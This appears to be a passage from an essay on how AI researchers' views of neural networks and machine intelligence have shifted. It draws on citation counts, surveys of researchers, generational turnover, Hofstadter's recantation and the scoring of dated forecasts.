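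This revival followed a result that might have come sooner. Paul Werbos had worked out a similar method in the 1970s and met resistance when he tried to apply it to neural networks. An earlier computer could easily have run the exclusive-or experiment. If each example takes about a hundred steps of arithmetic, the whole training takes roughly 220,000 steps, and the fastest computers of the mid-1960s could do about a million a second.

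Useful networks needed far more computation and data than researchers had in 1969. In 2012 Hinton and his colleagues in Toronto won an annual image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Training their network took about 5 × 10^17 steps, or some 15,000 years at a million steps a second, and more than a million labelled photographs. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong post, argues that special hardware would not have made such training possible, because it would have needed an unaffordable area of silicon, whereas an ordinary computer reuses the same small circuit.

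The lack of computing power and data is a good explanation of why neural networks were not much use before the 2010s. It doesn't explain why so few people looked for a training method in the 1970s, when experiments to test Minsky and Papert's guess would have needed few resources.

### Counting papers

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) traced the same rivalry through citations. It used the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and separated the two camps by terms such as "expert system" for the symbolic side and "perceptron" for the neural side. Symbolic AI was ahead through the 1970s and 1980s, and neural networks later overtook it. The paper says the symbolic camp had long mocked and ostracised the neural camp.

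Citations measure attention, not agreement. A paper that mentions perceptrons only to dismiss them still contains the word. The database also covers journals better than conferences, where much AI research appears.

*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), an *MIT Technology Review* article, counted words in the abstracts of every paper in the "artificial intelligence" section of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, up to 18 November 2018. Among the hundred most common words, those connected with hand-written knowledge, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", declined the most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew the most. Neural networks competed with several other learning methods until the 2012 contest, after which mentions of neural networks rose sharply. Mentions of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards,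 also rose sharply after AlphaGo's victories.

The timing of these rises suggests that researchers were responding to results. But a count can't distinguish researchers who found a result convincing from those who followed their colleagues or the funding, because both groups use the same words in their abstracts. As Hao acknowledged, the archive's AI section also holds only a fraction of the field's work and begins in 1993, so it doesn't cover the years when researchers dropped neural networks.

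Hao saw a different favourite in every decade: neural networks in the 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, expert knowledge in the 1980s, two statistical methods after that, and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep neural networks might soon end. The leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks. If only fashion had driven the earlier changes, another should have followed by now. The simplest explanation for why none has is that deep neural networks kept producing results.

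### What researchers believe, and what they think others believe

Surveys measure belief directly. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of human language by computer, in May and June of that year, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Respondents gave their own opinion of each statement and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with it. The analysis covers 327 people, each with at least two recent papers in the field's main venues.

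| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough for practically any important problem in the field | 17% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| A model that also has images or other sensory data could do so | 67% |

On average, respondents guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree with the statement about scaling, which was their largest error in the survey. They also underestimated support for linguistic structure by at least 12 percentage points. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average.

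Mistakes like this can produce a fashion that hardly anyone believes in. Michael and colleagues point out that young researchers may avoid a topic they think is important because they expect reviewers not to value it. If enough of them do this, the literature and its citation counts will suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and only a survey of this kind could reveal the error.

Opinion also varied by region. In the United States, 61 per cent thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 per cent in Europe. Researchers on both continents read the same papers, so published evidence can't explain the whole gap. The two groups may use the word "understand" differently, which the survey deliberately left undefined.

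The sample was about 5 per cent of the people who qualified. Americans were heavily overrepresented and Asian researchers underrepresented, and more than a third of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Two-thirds were academics and about a fifth were students. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding computing power and data to current approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or surpasses human cognition. Someone who holds this view can still expect neural networks to succeed with a new idea added.

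Just over half of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 61.8 per cent of those thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The AI systems that settled famous conjectures in 2026 make this estimate look too high, because they are built on neural networks, though symbolic programs checked some of their proofs. The AAAI report describes formal reasoning as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI. A neural network researcher in 1975 might have said roughly the same about neural networks compared with symbolic AI.

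These two surveys can't show a change of mind, because their questions and respondents were different. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers the same question in 2022 and in late 2023, which was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second, which had 2,778 respondents. A thirteen-year shift in one year, just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, looks like a response to evidence. But when they asked in 2023 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. The answers depended so much on wording that the researchers' opinions were probably not very firm to begin with.

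### Change by generations

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a similar idea in a 2019 paper. They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who had died while still active, and compared each one's field with similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published about 20 per cent fewer papers in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the deceased published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists were new to the field.

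Few of the dead scientists could have blocked newcomers through journals or grant committees. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Because the study used comparison fields, it is much better evidence than an anecdote, but the effect is moderate and the study did not include computer science.

Neural networks fit half of this pattern, because much of the revival came from outsiders. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, cited by Olazaran, three-quarters had entered the field since 1984, and more of them came from electrical engineering and the physical sciences than from computer science. But the revival did not depend on its critics dying. Minsky and Papert both lived until 2016, and in 1988 they published a new attack on the revived networks. When Minsky opened a conference talk that year by saying that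 everybody seemed to think he was the devil, the newcomers applauded and then continued their work.

So the prevailing view in a field can change because newcomers arrive, even if few existing members change their minds. Paper counts don't show whether this has happened unless someone tracks individual authors. The newcomers may still have had good reasons for their views, and back-propagation gave those in neural networks a reason to enter the field.

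### Redefining intelligence

People can also keep an objection after a machine succeeds by deciding that the task never required intelligence. Turing noticed in 1948 that we are less inclined to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. In 1961 Minsky wrote that "intelligence" seemed to mean little more than "the complex of performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand", which would mean that a performance stops counting as intelligent once we understand it.

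Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the founders for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), found the pattern throughout the field. Whenever someone got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point by defining intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet."

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who made Tesler's remark famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), later became an example of it. He guessed in the book that no chess-only program would ever beat everyone, because that would take general intelligence. In February 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought." He now thought a program could play chess without thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

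Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess was a poor test of intelligence. A success can show either that the machine is intelligent or that the test was poor, but if a critic always chooses the second explanation, no machine could ever count against the objection. Minsky, McCorduck and Tesler offered observations, but nobody seems to have measured how often critics do this. It would also be unfair to treat critics as one person, since someone who says in 2026 that proofs don't need understanding may never have said that they do.

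### Hofstadter takes it back

In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3 was clueless. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it had answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. In an interview published at the end of June 2023, he said he had been wrong to expect that human-level machines would take centuries to arrive, if they ever did. He called it traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

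He also named a theoretical belief that had failed, that a mind needs loops in which signals return to where they started. He was surprised that a network whose signals only move forward, one word at a time, could do so much. He still did not like the technology, and that July he complained in *The Atlantic* about an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice.

Such open recantations are rare. Most of the objections on Turing's list faded without anyone announcing that they had been mistaken, so there is no record of when or why people dropped them. Hofstadter recorded when and why he changed his mind, and so did Hinton when he reversed his view of digital machines. Armer and Scriven also recorded that they had changed their minds, but too early for a machine's success at conversation to have been the cause.

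Even people who openly recant don't always know why they changed their minds. Hofstadter spoke within two months of Hinton's widely reported departure from Google, when many well-known researchers were voicing alarm. The new models were surely part of the reason for his change of view, but we can't tell from his account how much the other researchers' alarm also influenced him.

### Forecasts written down beforehand

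Dated forecasts would help with this. If Dreyfus had attached a date and a probability to his remark about amateur chess, nobody could have disputed whether it was a forecast.

Probabilities also make it possible to score forecasters. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, both overconfidence and hedging lead to worse scores.

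For objections to machine intelligence, the forecaster should also write down what a success would mean. Levesque and his colleagues nearly did this with Winograd schemas. The original claim was in print, so when some of the test's developers later decided it had been too weak, people could at least see that they had revised their view.

A series of such forecasts would show when each person's view changed. Revisions made just after a machine did something the forecaster had called unlikely would suggest a response to evidence, while a shift by many people in a year without new results would look more like fashion. Rodney Brooks has kept a similar record since January 2018, when he published dated predictions about robots, AI, driverless cars and space travel. He scores them himself every New Year. This method can't be used for every objection. Searle's allowed for a machine that gives perfect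 answers, so it makes no prediction to score.
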